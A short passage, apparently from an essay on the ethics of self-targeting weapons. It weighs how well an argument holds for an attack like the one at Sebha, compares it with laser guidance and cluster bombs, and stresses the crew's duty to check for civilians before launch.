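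This reply works well for an attack like the one at Sebha, provided that the crews had good reason to think no civilians were in the search boxes. It works less well if laser guidance could have done the job, because then the fair comparison is with a person choosing each vehicle, not with a cluster bomb. It is weakest when a crew fires into a district where they expect to find tanks but have not identified a particular group and may know little about what else is there. A short flight reduces the risk that the situation will change after launch, but it does not make up for the crew's failure to check the area beforehand.
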